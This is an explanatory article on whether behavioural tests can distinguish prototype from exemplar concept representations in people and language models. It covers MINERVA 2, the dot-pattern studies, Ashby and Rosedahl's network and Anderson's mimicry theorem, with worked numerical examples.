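# Whether behavioural tests can distinguish internal concept representations in language models

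## What are prototypes, exemplars and behavioural tests?

Categorisation is sorting things into kinds, as when someone identifies an animal on the lawn as a bird. Large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, do something that looks very similar. Any system that sorts things must have some knowledge of the kinds it sorts them into. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued over what form this knowledge takes in people and whether behaviour can reveal that form. The same questions arise for language models, but researchers with access to a model's files can also measure what happens inside it.

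Most people consider a canary a more typical bird than a penguin. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, explain such judgements by characteristic properties such as flying and singing, which canaries have and penguins lack. Someone who calls a robin a typical bird may remember an average bird, smallish and winged, and find the robin close to it. Or they may remember only many particular birds, and find the robin close to a lot of them. They would judge the robin typical in either case. The psychologist Rosch, whose studies in the 1970s made typicality central to the subject, did not claim that it settled which kind of memory people use, and warned that her principles of categorisation were not a model of how adults process categories.

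In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho distinguish two terms that writers often use interchangeably: the category *dog* consists of all the dogs in the world, while the concept *dog* is whatever psychological state signifies thoughts of dogs. A *category* is therefore a set of things, and a *concept representation* is whatever inside a person or model holds its knowledge of a category and is used when it categorises.

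A *stored prototype* is a single summary of a category, such as the average of its members, that a person or model forms during learning and keeps. In Smith and Medin's (1981) bird example, one description covers robins, chickens and the family's pet canary, with no separate entry for each. They were describing an older theory in which the summary is a strict definition. A prototype is looser, so an ostrich can fit it badly and still be a bird. An *exemplar store* is a memory of separate category members, with no summary kept. *The generalized context model* (2012), a handbook chapter on the best-known exemplar theory, describes a person's knowledge of birds as a vast collection of remembered sparrows, robins, eagles and ostriches.

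A system that stores exemplars can also produce summaries, which causes much of the difficulty in telling exemplars from prototypes. A *computed summary* is a category summary that a system works out from its exemplar store at the moment of use. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed how this could work with a computer simulation named MINERVA 2. Every experience leaves its own trace, a row of features that each take the value −1, 0 or +1. The program compares a cue, such as a category name, with all the traces at once. It cubes each trace's similarity to the cue to get the trace's activation, so a trace with similarity 0.8 receives 0.512 and a trace with similarity 0.2 receives 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1. It then multiplies each trace's features by that trace's activation and sums the results for each feature. Features that the strongly activated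 traces share remain in the sum, while their differences mostly cancel. The result looks like a prototype of the category, but no prototype was in memory before the cue arrived.

The dispute is more about when people form summaries, at learning or at use, than about whether they have them. *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory* (Jones, 2018) contrasts two computer models of word meaning that start from the same table, a record of which words occur in which documents. Latent Semantic Analysis compresses the table to about 300 dimensions during learning and keeps the compressed version, permanently losing much of the detail specific to single contexts. Peter Kwantes's Constructed Semantics Model keeps the table itself. When it receives a word, it blends the records of all the words in memory, each in proportion to its overlap with the word received. Jones describes this blend as an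 ad hoc prototype. Both models can find that two synonyms are alike even if the two never appear in the same document.

The psychologist Larry Barsalou described the trade-off between prototypes and exemplars in a reply that Tomasello (1998) passed on to a linguistics mailing list in *Croft's Question*. Prototypes require a lot of computation during learning but little storage or computation afterwards, whereas exemplars are simple to record but require a lot of storage, and a lot of computation when they are used. This trade-off does not determine which one a given system has.

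### The two standard models

Both theories have a standard mathematical form, and the two forms share most of their parts. Each item is a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size or colour. The distance between items x and y adds up their differences on the separate dimensions,

d(x, y) = w₁·|x₁ − y₁| + w₂·|x₂ − y₂| + …

where the w's lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1, and express how much each dimension counts. (Psychologists call them attention weights. They have nothing to do with the attention or the weights of a language model.) *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, a commentary on a 2024 paper, sets out both models in this notation. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

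s = exp(−c·d)

Two identical items have similarity 1. The sensitivity parameter c sets how fast similarity drops as the distance between items grows. At a distance of 2, similarity is about 0.14 if c is 1 and about 0.002 if c is 3.

The models part company over what the new item x meets in memory. In the prototype model it meets the mean of the category:

S(A) = exp(−c·d(x, mean of A))

In the exemplar model, of which Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model is the usual version, it meets every stored member a, and the similarities add up:

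S(A) = Σ exp(−c·d(x, a)), over all stored members a of A

The prototype model averages the examples before computing a similarity, while the exemplar model computes a similarity to each example and then adds the results. The order can change the outcome because the exponential function used to compute similarity is not linear.

A choice rule turns these totals into the probability of a response. With two categories, A and B,

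P(A | x) = S(A)^γ / (S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) is the response-scaling parameter, which *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* describes as the level of deterministic responding. At γ = 1, a person who finds an item three times as similar to A as to B answers "A" 75% of the time. When γ is large, the same person nearly always answers "A".

In an invented example, size is the only dimension, and c and γ are both 1. The birds in memory have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 10, the last being an ostrich, so their mean is 4. The mammals have sizes 7, 8 and 9, with a mean of 8. For a new animal of size 2, the prototype model gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 and the exemplar model gives it 0.99, a difference that would take thousands of trials to detect. Typical items tend to produce this kind of close agreement. For a new animal of size 10, the prototype model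 gives "bird" a probability of 0.02, because the animal is far from the average bird and near the average mammal. The exemplar model gives 0.64, because the animal matches the stored ostrich exactly. Medin and Rips note that similarity to a prototype and similarity to stored examples are usually highly correlated, and for some arrangements of members the two models agree exactly.

*Capturing human categorization of natural images* divides any prototype or exemplar model into a description of the category, a similarity function, and a function that links similarities to choices. Only the description is a representation. The two functions belong to the *process*, the operations that turn a representation into a response. Predictions require both a representation and a process, and some real inferences have failed for this reason.

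In a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs. They then gave the most extreme classification ratings to the two prototypes, which they had never seen, but were most confident of recognising certain other descriptions that had appeared often in training. John Anderson and two colleagues concluded that people learn about both instances and more abstract characteristics. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, reproduced the pattern with a model that stores only exemplars and has a single free parameter. The model classifies an item by dividing its similarity to one club's members by its similarity to all members, and recognises it by adding up its similarity to all the stored exemplars. The predicted and observed rank orders correlated at .95 for classification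 and .94 for recognition. The fit is only ordinal, and one item seemed much more familiar to people than the model predicted, but the result shows that two patterns of behaviour do not necessarily imply two kinds of memory.

Psychologists speak of *mimicry* when a model with one kind of representation reproduces the behaviour of a model with another kind. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued that the exponent γ makes the exemplar model needlessly complex and lets it mimic a prototype model. Myung, Pitt and Navarro (2007) examined this claim in *Does response scaling cause the generalized context model to mimic a prototype* by measuring how complex the models are and how far each could mimic the other.

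The parameter γ matters more in the exemplar model than in the prototype model. In the prototype model, raising exp(−c·d) to the power γ gives exp(−γ·c·d), so γ and c affect choices only through their product. A person with c = 2 and γ = 1 behaves exactly like a person with c = 1 and γ = 2. In the exemplar model, the exponent applies to a sum, so γ and c generally have different effects. The prototype case is a small example of a failure of *identifiability*, the property that the available evidence fits only one of the hypotheses being considered. However many choices we observe, they can identify only the product γ·c, not its two factors.

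Prototype and exemplar models are two ends of a range. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) points out that the models technically differ only in how many points represent a category, from one in a prototype model to one per remembered member in an exemplar model. A learner might instead keep three points for birds, such as one each for songbirds, waterfowl and the large flightless kinds. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) explains that, in statistical terms, a prototype model estimates the distribution of a category's members by fitting a curve of fixed shape, while an exemplar model estimates it directly from the data points. Mixtures of several curves lie in between. A test that rules out a single average therefore does not establish that the system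 has kept every instance.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. The model turns each token in a prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of layers, each of which recomputes them. The resulting numbers are the *activations*, which depend on both the prompt and the weights. *Attention* is the operation that lets the computation at one token draw on the activations at earlier tokens, in proportions that the model computes for each text. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

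A language model can get information about a category from its training or from the prompt. If a prompt asks whether a robin is a bird and gives no examples, the model has to rely on *in-weights information*, which is stored in its parameters during training. If the prompt describes twenty imaginary animals, labels each one "dax" or "not dax", and asks about a twenty-first, the model can use *in-context information*, which comes from the prompt. Most prompts involve both, since even a description of an imaginary animal uses words whose meanings the model learned in training.

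### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is the answer itself. A tester asks whether an ostrich is a bird, or how typical a bird it is on a scale from 1 to 7, and records the reply. This measurement is coarse because different probabilities can produce the same answer. In the invented case above, both models would nearly always have called the animal of size 2 a bird, so their answers would not have shown the difference between 0.98 and 0.99.

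Output probabilities are a finer measure. If a prompt stops just before the category name, the tester can compare the probabilities of "bird" and "mammal" as the next token. Psychologists have to estimate such probabilities from proportions. If 30 of 40 participants choose a label, the model of categorisation has to predict 0.75. A known weakness of this averaging, which Nosofsky acknowledges in his reanalysis, is that individuals may differ in their parameters. With a language model, the tester can get the probability for a single system and a single prompt if the model's owner discloses it. Otherwise, the tester can estimate it by repeating the prompt many times and counting the answers.

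A tester can also change the prompt or the model and see how the behaviour shifts. They might remove one labelled example from the prompt or reorder the examples. They might instead train the model further on new examples, but this alters its weights, so strictly speaking they are comparing two systems. The nearest human counterpart is an experiment in which people learn an artificial category and then sort unfamiliar items.

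All of this evidence is behavioural. A *behavioural test*, or black-box test, uses only a system's inputs and outputs, including output probabilities where available. Further training counts as behavioural testing as long as the tester supplies examples and reads outputs without looking at the weights.

An *internal method*, or white-box method, reads or changes a model's weights or activations. One common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether the animal in the prompt is a bird. Another is the *causal intervention*, in which the researcher changes an internal state and observes whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a researcher could replace the model's activations for "robin" with those for "ostrich" and check whether the model then rates a robin as a less typical bird. An intervention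 ends with observing an output, as a behavioural test does, but it counts as an internal method because the researcher changes the model's internal state to produce that output.

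## When do a stored prototype and stored exemplars predict the same behaviour?

The prototype model averages before it computes similarity and the exemplar model computes similarity first, but the order makes no difference if the measure of similarity is linear. The simplest linear measure is the *inner product*, which multiplies two items' values on each dimension and adds the products. For a test item x and members a,

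average of (x · a) over all members = x · (mean of the members)

Suppose a category has four members, (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0), and therefore has mean (1, 1). The inner products of a test item (2, 1) with the members are 4, 2, 6 and 0, which average 3. Its inner product with the mean is also 3. These two values are equal for every test item and every set of members. If a system's responses depend only on this value, a tester who sees only the responses cannot tell whether the system stored the four members or just their mean.

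Strictly speaking, the exemplar model uses the sum, 12, not the average. Both rank items within one category the same way, because the sum is always four times the average, but the choice matters when a large category competes with a small one.

With squared distance, a stored prototype and stored exemplars rank items within a category identically. The average squared distance from an item to the members equals the item's squared distance to their mean plus the members' spread, which is their own average squared distance from that mean and is the same for every item. For (2, 1), the squared distances to the members are 1, 5, 1 and 5, which average 3. The squared distance to the mean is 1, and the spread is 2. The prototype and exemplars can still disagree about which of two categories an item belongs to if one category is more spread out than the other.

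### How sensitivity changes the ranking

The standard psychological models use s = exp(−c·d) instead of these measures. This function is not linear, and the sensitivity c determines how closely the prototype and exemplar models agree. With d as straight-line distance, we can compare two test items: the mean (1, 1), which the system has never seen, and the old member (2, 0).

The mean lies 1.41 from every member, so at c = 1 its average similarity to them is 0.243. The old member has similarity 1 to itself, 0.135 to each of two other members and 0.059 to the farthest one, for an average of 0.332. The exemplar model therefore favours the old member. At lower values of c it favours the mean:

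| Sensitivity c | Unseen mean (1, 1) | Old member (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.868 | 0.848 |
| 0.3 | 0.654 | 0.631 |
| 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.251 |

The order reverses just below c = 0.5. When c is large, only an exact match adds much similarity, and the old member has one. When c is small, similarity falls almost linearly with distance, so the order depends on average distance to the members, which is 1.41 for the mean and 1.71 for the old member.

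A stored prototype at (1, 1) favours the unseen mean at every value of c, because the mean matches it exactly. So if people find the unseen mean more typical than an old member, they may have stored the mean, or stored the members and have a low c. If they find the old member more typical, a single stored prototype cannot explain that judgement without further assumptions.

The reversal also depends on how the model measures distance. If distance is instead the weighted sum of differences, with a weight of one half on each dimension, the mean is at distance 1 from every member. The old member is at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, which also average 1. The old member now scores higher than the mean at every value of c, though by only 0.002 at c = 0.1. An exemplar store can therefore produce the same ranking as a prototype under one distance measure and narrowly fail to under another. The distance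 measure is part of the process, so this difference is not evidence about what the system has stored.

### The dot-pattern experiments

If c fell as memories faded, an exemplar store would favour old members soon after learning and their unseen mean later. Psychologists found a very similar change in people and took it as evidence for stored prototypes.

Hintzman traces this line of research to a 1968 article by Michael Posner and Steven Keele. Their participants learned to sort patterns of randomly placed dots into categories. The experimenters made each category's members by distorting one parent pattern, sometimes slightly and sometimes heavily, and never showed the parent during training. Jones reports that people classified the trained patterns best, but classified the unseen parent better than other new patterns. After a delay, they did better on the parent than on the trained patterns.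 Hintzman credits the delay result to a second article by Posner and Keele, from 1970, and to several other groups. In some of these studies, performance on the trained patterns fell only to the parent's level.

The natural interpretation was that people form a prototype during learning, keep it alongside their memories of individual patterns, and forget it more slowly than those memories. According to Jones, the experiment's result was a key basis for Endel Tulving's 1972 proposal that general knowledge and memory for particular events are held in separate stores.

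Two other consistent findings seemed to fit the prototype account. People classified new patterns better when the patterns were closer to the parent pattern and when the category had more training members. But people also wrongly put random patterns into large categories more often than into small ones, which is odd if large categories have more accurate prototypes.

Even after a delay, people also classified old patterns better than equally distorted new ones. A stored average predicts this advantage, as Hintzman points out in a footnote, although researchers took it as a sign that memories of single patterns survived. A learner can store the average of the patterns they saw, but not the parent that the experimenter drew. A sample's mean usually lies closer to the members of that sample than to other members of the population, so the old patterns have an advantage even if the learner remembers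 none of them individually.

### How MINERVA 2 reproduces the pattern

Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which stores only single traces, reproduced these results. Its retrieval rule starts from the similarity between a cue P and trace number i, T(i):

S(i) = (1/N) · Σ P(j)·T(i, j), over all features j

N counts the features for which the cue or the trace has a value other than zero. The trace's activation is A(i) = S(i)³, and feature j of the program's reply, which he calls the *echo*, is

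C(j) = Σ A(i)·T(i, j), over all traces i

To imitate the dot-pattern experiments, he gave each trace 23 features, 10 for the category's name and 13 for the pattern. He generated three parent patterns at random and made each member by reversing the sign of 4 of its parent's 13 features. The three categories had 3, 6 and 9 members, so memory held 18 traces, none of which was a parent pattern.

When he cued the program with a category's name, the pattern part of the echo resembled the missing parent. Over 20 simulated participants, the average correlation between echo and parent was .62 for the smallest category, .73 for the middle one and .79 for the largest. In one example from the largest category, the echo differed in sign from the parent on only one feature, while every stored member differed on four.

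To test classification, he cued the program with a pattern and no name, and chose the category whose name best matched the name part of the echo. He then simulated forgetting by resetting each stored feature to zero with probability .75, and tested again. Across 300 simulated participants, forgetting reduced performance less on the parents than on the old patterns. The simulation also reproduced the other findings. Accuracy rose with category size and closeness to the parent, and old patterns kept their advantage over equally distorted new ones. The program assigned 34% of random patterns to the largest category and 22% to the smallest.

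The retrieval rule explains the parent's slower forgetting. In the nine-member category, an old pattern matches its own trace on all 13 pattern features, which contributes 13³, or 2,197. The other eight traces add about 586 on average, for a total of about 2,783. The parent matches each of the nine traces on nine features and mismatches it on four, a net match of 5, so its total is nine times 5³, or 1,125. (N affects both cues alike and cancels out.) With fresh memories, the old pattern therefore sends about two and a half times as much activation towards the right name as the parent does. After the simulated forgetting, the average totals are about 98 for the old pattern and 104 for the parent, because the old pattern has lost its one close match while the parent still has nine weaker ones. Hintzman describes the old pattern as having better information and the parent as having more redundancy.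 A slowly decaying prototype would produce the same curves, but the program contains no such prototype.

An earlier program, MINERVA 1, which Hintzman built with Ludlam in 1980, classified a pattern by finding the single stored trace closest to it. It produced essentially the same difference in forgetting. An exemplar store can therefore give this result whether retrieval uses only the closest trace or all of them.

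The program's results agree with human results qualitatively. Hintzman did not try to fit the size of any human effect, and the simulated forgetting was at first faster than people's, especially for new patterns in the larger categories. Storing six copies of each member slowed the forgetting and brought the curves closer to the human ones. This is reasonable if people study each pattern several times, but he adjusted the process after seeing the mismatch.

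### When a prototype seemed necessary

In 1981, Homa and colleagues looked for results that stored exemplars could not explain. They trained people on categories of 5, 10 and 20 patterns, then tested them on distorted versions of those same patterns. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, but it fell less for larger categories. They took this to mean that people relied more on a prototype, and less on single memories, as categories grew. They also rejected the three exemplar models they tested, but this did not rule out exemplar memory in general. None of the three let every trace contribute in proportion to its similarity to the test pattern, as MINERVA 2 does, and when Hintzman ran a comparable test on MINERVA 2, it produced the same interaction between distortion and category size.

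Posner and Keele also found that people who trained on more varied patterns did better on new ones, which seemed to show that variety helps people abstract a prototype. MINERVA 2 at first gave the opposite result. However, Posner and Keele had trained everyone to the same level of performance, and the group with more varied patterns had needed many more trials to reach it. When Hintzman stored ten copies of each moderately distorted pattern and one copy of each slightly distorted one, the moderately distorted set gave better results in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all 6 that involved new distortions. Homa and Cultice's 1984 data support him, since people given equal numbers of trials did better after training on the less distorted patterns. But in four experiments by Peterson and colleagues, people trained to the same level of performance still did better with the less varied patterns.

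A 1981 study by Elio and John Anderson tested how well people classified new items that were equally similar to two learned members of a category. People did better when both members shared the same features with the new item than when each shared different features with it. Elio and Anderson argued that people must have stored a generalisation about the shared features, because the new item's similarity to the separate members was the same in both cases.

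MINERVA 2's first echo is consistent with Elio and Anderson's reasoning. The program was right 70.9% of the time in the first situation and 68.2% in the second, which is not a reliable difference. But Hintzman had already let the program use its echo as a new cue to clean up blurred category names. On the second echo the scores were 72.4% and 61.9%, and on the third they were 72.1% and 57.0%. Feeding the echo back allows similar traces to reinforce each other, so the relation between the two members starts to matter. Since the memory stayed the same and only retrieval ran for longer, this shows that the effect does not require a stored generalisation. However, most of the gap came from worse performance in the second situation, and the simulation used abstract features rather than Elio and Anderson's materials.

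Jones calls MINERVA 2 an existence proof, and argues that one store is more economical than two if it can produce all the same effects. But economy could favour either side. MINERVA 2 has fewer kinds of memory, while a prototype model needs only three averages where MINERVA 2 needs 18 traces. Hintzman's theory also allows people to store abstractions. Consciously reflecting on an echo can leave a trace of its own, and he thought it very likely that this sometimes happens.

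### Barsalou's claim

In a 1985 study of why some members of a category are more typical than others, Larry Barsalou remarked that similarity to a category's average and average similarity to its members are functionally equivalent for predicting typicality. The equivalence is exact for inner products and squared distances. For exponential similarity, it is a good approximation only when sensitivity is low. Prototype and exemplar models are also more likely to agree on typicality judgements because these rank items within one category. When two categories compete, differences in their size and spread can make the two models' predictions diverge.

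The approximation can still fail on real data. *Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) used the same general framework to fit an exemplar model and a prototype model to typicality ratings for 12 everyday concepts. The exemplar model fitted both the average ratings and individual participants' ratings better.

Barsalou's 1990 chapter, *On the indistinguishability of exemplar memory and abstraction in category representation*, makes the stronger claim that the two cannot be distinguished. The basic argument for such a claim does not depend on the similarity function. A system that has kept (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0) can average them when a question arrives and compare the test item with the result. This computed summary gives the same answers as a stored prototype at every value of c because the system does the same calculation, only later. More generally, an exemplar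 store that keeps everything a learner would have summarised can produce the summary on demand.

A stored prototype can less easily reproduce the behaviour of stored exemplars. A system that has kept only the mean, (1, 1), cannot distinguish those four members from the pair (1, 0) and (1, 2), which have the same mean. If people's answers depend on which set they studied, they must have kept more than the mean. But a summary can also include other information, such as how much the members vary or which features tend to occur together, and each addition lets it reproduce more of what an exemplar store can do.

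For example, context can change typicality ratings. In a 1983 study by Roth and Shoben, people normally rated tea a more typical beverage than milk, but reversed the order after reading about a truck driver having a doughnut and a beverage at a truck stop. A single fixed prototype of *beverage* cannot easily produce both rankings. MINERVA 2 produces a similar reversal if its traces include features of the setting, because the setting then affects which traces become active. A prototype model could also account for the reversal by storing a separate summary for each kind of setting, or by letting the setting change the attention weights.

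Barsalou's claim is therefore most convincing for whole families of models whose processes can vary freely. Two particular models whose processes are fixed in advance can make different predictions, and some experiments on people rely on this difference. His claim is also narrower than John Anderson's 1978 theorem, which concerns mental representations of any kind.

### The same predictions from changed connections

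MINERVA 2 shows that an exemplar store can behave like a prototype. *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory* (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017) describes a network that behaves like an exemplar store without keeping separate memories of the exemplars. The network has a large array of sensory units, each of which responds most strongly to one particular stimulus, and one response unit for each category. Ashby and Rosedahl place the response units in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives signals from almost the whole cortex.

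When a stimulus appears, each sensory unit responds with strength exp(−d/σ), where d is the distance from the stimulus to the unit's preferred one and σ sets how broadly the unit responds. After a correct response, the connection from each sensory unit to the chosen response unit grows in proportion to how active the sensory unit was. After training, the connection from sensory unit k to response unit A therefore has the strength

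w(k, A) = constant × Σ exp(−d(k, a)/σ), over all correct A trials

This is the exemplar model's sum of similarities, with c equal to 1/σ. If σ and the constant are both 1 and the network trains once on each member of the four-member category, the connection from the unit for (1, 1) grows by 0.243 on every trial and reaches 0.972, although that stimulus has never appeared. The connection from the unit for (2, 0) reaches 1.330. Both strengths are four times the values in the table for c = 1. When (1, 1) appears, the network uses the strength of one connection without retrieving earlier stimuli or comparing anything with them.

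The remaining steps convert strengths into choices. Each response unit takes the logarithm of its input and adds a bias and random noise, and the more active unit determines the response. If the noise follows a double exponential distribution, the probability of answering "A" equals A's share of the total strength. This is the exemplar model's choice rule with γ = 1 and an added response bias.

The network has no stored prototype, because it keeps no single average. It also has no exemplar store in the usual sense, because each connection holds a running total from many trials. Ashby and Rosedahl suggest that the strength of a connection could count as an "exemplar representation", but activating it produces a tendency to respond "A" or "B" and does not retrieve a memory. During learning, the network has already done the summing that the exemplar model does at the moment of choice.

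Exact equivalence requires five assumptions, some of which are biologically implausible. One is that errors leave all connections unchanged, and another is that every correct trial has the same strengthening effect. Ashby and Rosedahl therefore simulated a more realistic version that kept only the assumption that the connections start out negligibly weak. They compared it with the exact version on four category structures from a 1986 study by Nosofsky. The squared correlations between the two sets of predictions were .999, .998, .981 and .955. When they fitted the standard exemplar model to the realistic version's responses, the lowest squared correlation was .981. They concluded that it is "probably fruitless" to choose between the two accounts by comparing how well they fit categorisation data.

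The equivalence covers only how often people choose each category once they have finished learning. In experiments that Ashby and Rosedahl review, delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds or more almost abolished learning of categories that require people to combine several dimensions, and switching the positions of the response buttons also harmed performance. Their network explains the first result by the timing of dopamine signals in the striatum, and the second by the fact that its final units control movements. These results do not contradict the exemplar equations, which describe neither feedback timing nor buttons. An exemplar theorist could try to explain them by adding assumptions about how people form memories and make responses.

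## Is there a proof that behaviour cannot fix the form of a representation?

MINERVA 2 and Ashby and Rosedahl's network are individual cases of mimicry. Anderson (1978) gave a general proof in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. He showed how to take any theory that combines a representation with a process and build a second theory that uses a different representation but predicts the same behaviour, including response times. The proof requires the second representation to preserve every distinction the first makes. Pictures and descriptions may both meet this condition, but a prototype often fails it.

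Anderson was writing about mental images. In the early 1970s, Roger Shepard and his students began to publish experiments on "mental rotation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mental Imagery*). People took longer to decide that one object was a rotated copy of another when the angle between the two was larger, and the time often increased linearly with the angle. Imagery theorists concluded that people hold something like a picture in mind and turn it. Their opponents thought that people store both visual and verbal information as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false (for instance, that two lines meet at a right angle).

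### How the proof works

Anderson divides thinking into three operations. An encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I. A transformation T turns one internal representation into another, and a decoding D turns an internal representation into a response R. In the simplest case,

R = D(T(E(S)))

An experimenter observes S, R and the time between them, but not E, T, D or the representations. *The Body of Evidence*, a review of what neuroscience can show about word meaning, uses the same scheme to ask whether experiments can distinguish abstract representations from ones tied to a particular sense.

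Anderson holds that a theory of representation has to include the encoding process E as well as a format. Someone who says only that people store formulas such as give(John, Mary, ball) has said very little, because a person could store that formula on hearing "Fred eats pizza".

Now take a second theory with a different format and its own encoding, E\*. Anderson's condition, which he calls *preservation of internal distinctions*, is that whenever E gives two stimuli different representations, E\* does so too. There must also be a computable rule, f⁻¹, that converts each representation in the second format into its counterpart in the first. The rule f converts in the other direction. The second theory can then use these processes:

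T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹

D\* = D∘f⁻¹

The symbol ∘ means that the operation on its right happens first. T\* therefore converts a representation into the first format, applies T, and converts the result back. If the first theory holds I, the second holds f(I), and

T\*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I))

The conversions in the middle cancel, leaving the counterpart of T(I) in the second theory. D\* converts this back to T(I) and applies D, so the response is D(T(I)), the same as in the first theory.

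For example, suppose T adds one, and f turns ordinary numerals into Roman ones. A system that holds IX can convert it to 9, add one to get 10, and convert the result to X. Someone who hears only its answers, "nine" and then "ten", cannot tell which numerals it uses.

The second theory goes through one step for every step of the first, so it can also match response times. But each of its steps may involve two conversions as well as the original operation, T. If T takes 20 milliseconds in the first theory, the second has to complete all three in that time. Anderson assumes that the second system is fast enough, and argues that nobody knows enough about the brain to rule this out. He also stresses that he has proved only that at least one suitable pair of processes exists. A simpler pair may exist too, and he thinks that in practice one usually does.

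### Rotating a letter in two formats

Anderson's worked example is a 1973 experiment by Lynn Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros that show which squares are filled. T turns the grid repeatedly by a small angle until the letter is upright. D then compares the grid with a stored upright letter and answers "yes" if the match is close enough. If each turn were 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees would need 12 turns, so larger tilts take longer.

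His propositional model represents the letter R as a list of statements. They describe R as six line segments and give the segments' shapes, lengths and end points, the angles between segments, and the angles of the important points relative to the letter's axis.

Taken literally, T\* would redraw the grid from these statements, turn it, and write a new description. But turning the grid changes only the statements that give the letter's orientation, so the model can skip the grid and change those angles directly. It too can do this 10 degrees at a time. Once the letter is upright, D\* compares its lengths and angles with those of the stored R, and can detect a mirror image because its angles differ.

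Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz, who defended imagery, had objected that propositional representations don't require gradual rotation. They argued that a half-turn should be especially easy in a propositional system, because the system could swap left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that pictures don't require gradual rotation either. A computer program that stores a picture as a set of points can turn it by 180 degrees with no more computation than by 10 degrees. Both models predict the human response times only because their designers made them rotate in small steps.

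### The objections

Anderson expected the objection that his two models do the same thing at every step, so the difference between them is almost meaningless. He agreed, and considered this part of his point. He was less willing to accept that a theory deserves credit for predicting a result that its rival had to be modified to fit. He argued that researchers often only feel that a result follows from a representation. When they do derive it, they rely on assumptions about the process, so a successful prediction supports the representation and process together.

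Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran the 1977 club experiment with Barbara Hayes-Roth, argued in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. The paper lists five fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories, and the belief that propositional models deserve as much credibility as image models because they can account for the same data. Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional descriptions are parsimonious, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

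The objection about invertible functions identifies a real limit of Anderson's theorem, which assumes that a description can contain everything in a picture. His description of R works most easily for clean letters made from a few types of line. If an R has a ragged edge, the grid preserves the raggedness, but a list of six smooth segments does not, and no rule can recover it from the list. If people's answers depend on the ragged edge, the list is wrong. A propositional theorist can add statements about the edge, but this changes the content of the representation as well as the process. Anderson's theorem therefore implies that behaviour cannot rule out the propositional format in general, but behaviour can still rule out some propositional theories.

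Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions, also criticised Anderson in 1979, and he returned to the dispute in a talk on Noam Chomsky, *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988). He calls two theories *weakly equivalent* if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, even by different mechanisms. *Strong equivalence* also requires the same cognitive states and operations. He imagines two theories that predict the same response times. One calculates the times from an equation, and the other derives them from the number of operations performed. He argues that psychologists would prefer the second, so they already care about more than matching responses and times.

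This example applies only partly to Anderson's construction, because his second theory takes the same number of steps as the first and does not calculate times from a separate equation. The duration of each step is harder to defend. If people use an operation in several tasks, an experimenter can estimate its speed in one task and hold it fixed in another. Anyone defending a mimic that requires rotation to be fast in one task and slow in the other must then explain the difference. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports Pylyshyn's view that "relative complexity evidence" is the main kind of evidence for choosing between programs with the same behaviour. This evidence compares how much harder one task is than another for a person and for a program. It is still behavioural, and it helps only if we accept some assumptions about which operations are basic and how long they take.

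Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original paper had conceded that considerations other than fit to behaviour might narrow the choice, but he expected little from them. A single format for everything would be more parsimonious, since one set of laws could then cover both words and pictures. He thought three formats would be more efficient, as in the programming language INTERLISP, which had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for spatial information and strings for sequences. A programmer could store an array as a list, but the program would then run much less efficiently. He thought people would have evolved specialised formats for similar reasons. He concluded that parsimony and efficiency might at best show whether people have one format or several, but not which formats they are.

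He made a larger exception for physiological data. He wrote that opening the brain and watching it operate on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the issue, but he considered such direct evidence unlikely. Brain scans can at least test predictions that choices cannot. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* fits a prototype model and an exemplar model to people's choices, then uses each to predict brain signals trial by trial. Both models may put the average item in the right category with high probability, but the prototype model predicts a much closer match between that item and memory. The signals can therefore separate two models that fit the choices equally well. They would not necessarily rule out a model that stores exemplars and computes a summary from them, because the summary would match the average item just as closely.

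These objections don't refute Anderson's theorem, but his conclusion holds only if the process is free to vary. Even then, behaviour can prove a theory wrong, and Anderson points out that this also rules out every other theory that makes the same predictions. In 1978 he saw no model of imagery that came close to accounting rigorously for the available data, and he thought building one was a more worthwhile goal than choosing between pictures and propositions.

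### Mimicry between prototypes and exemplars

Anderson's argument concerns pictures and propositions, so applying his theorem to categories is an inference from it, not one of his results. Suppose the representation is a prototype in the first theory and a set of exemplars in the second. The second theory can mimic the first if some rule turns every set of exemplars into the prototype that the first theory would have in its place. Averaging is such a rule, so it can serve as f⁻¹. The process D\* then averages the exemplars and produces the response that the prototype theory predicts. Many sets of exemplars share one mean, but the condition allows the second theory to preserve more distinctions than the mimicry requires.

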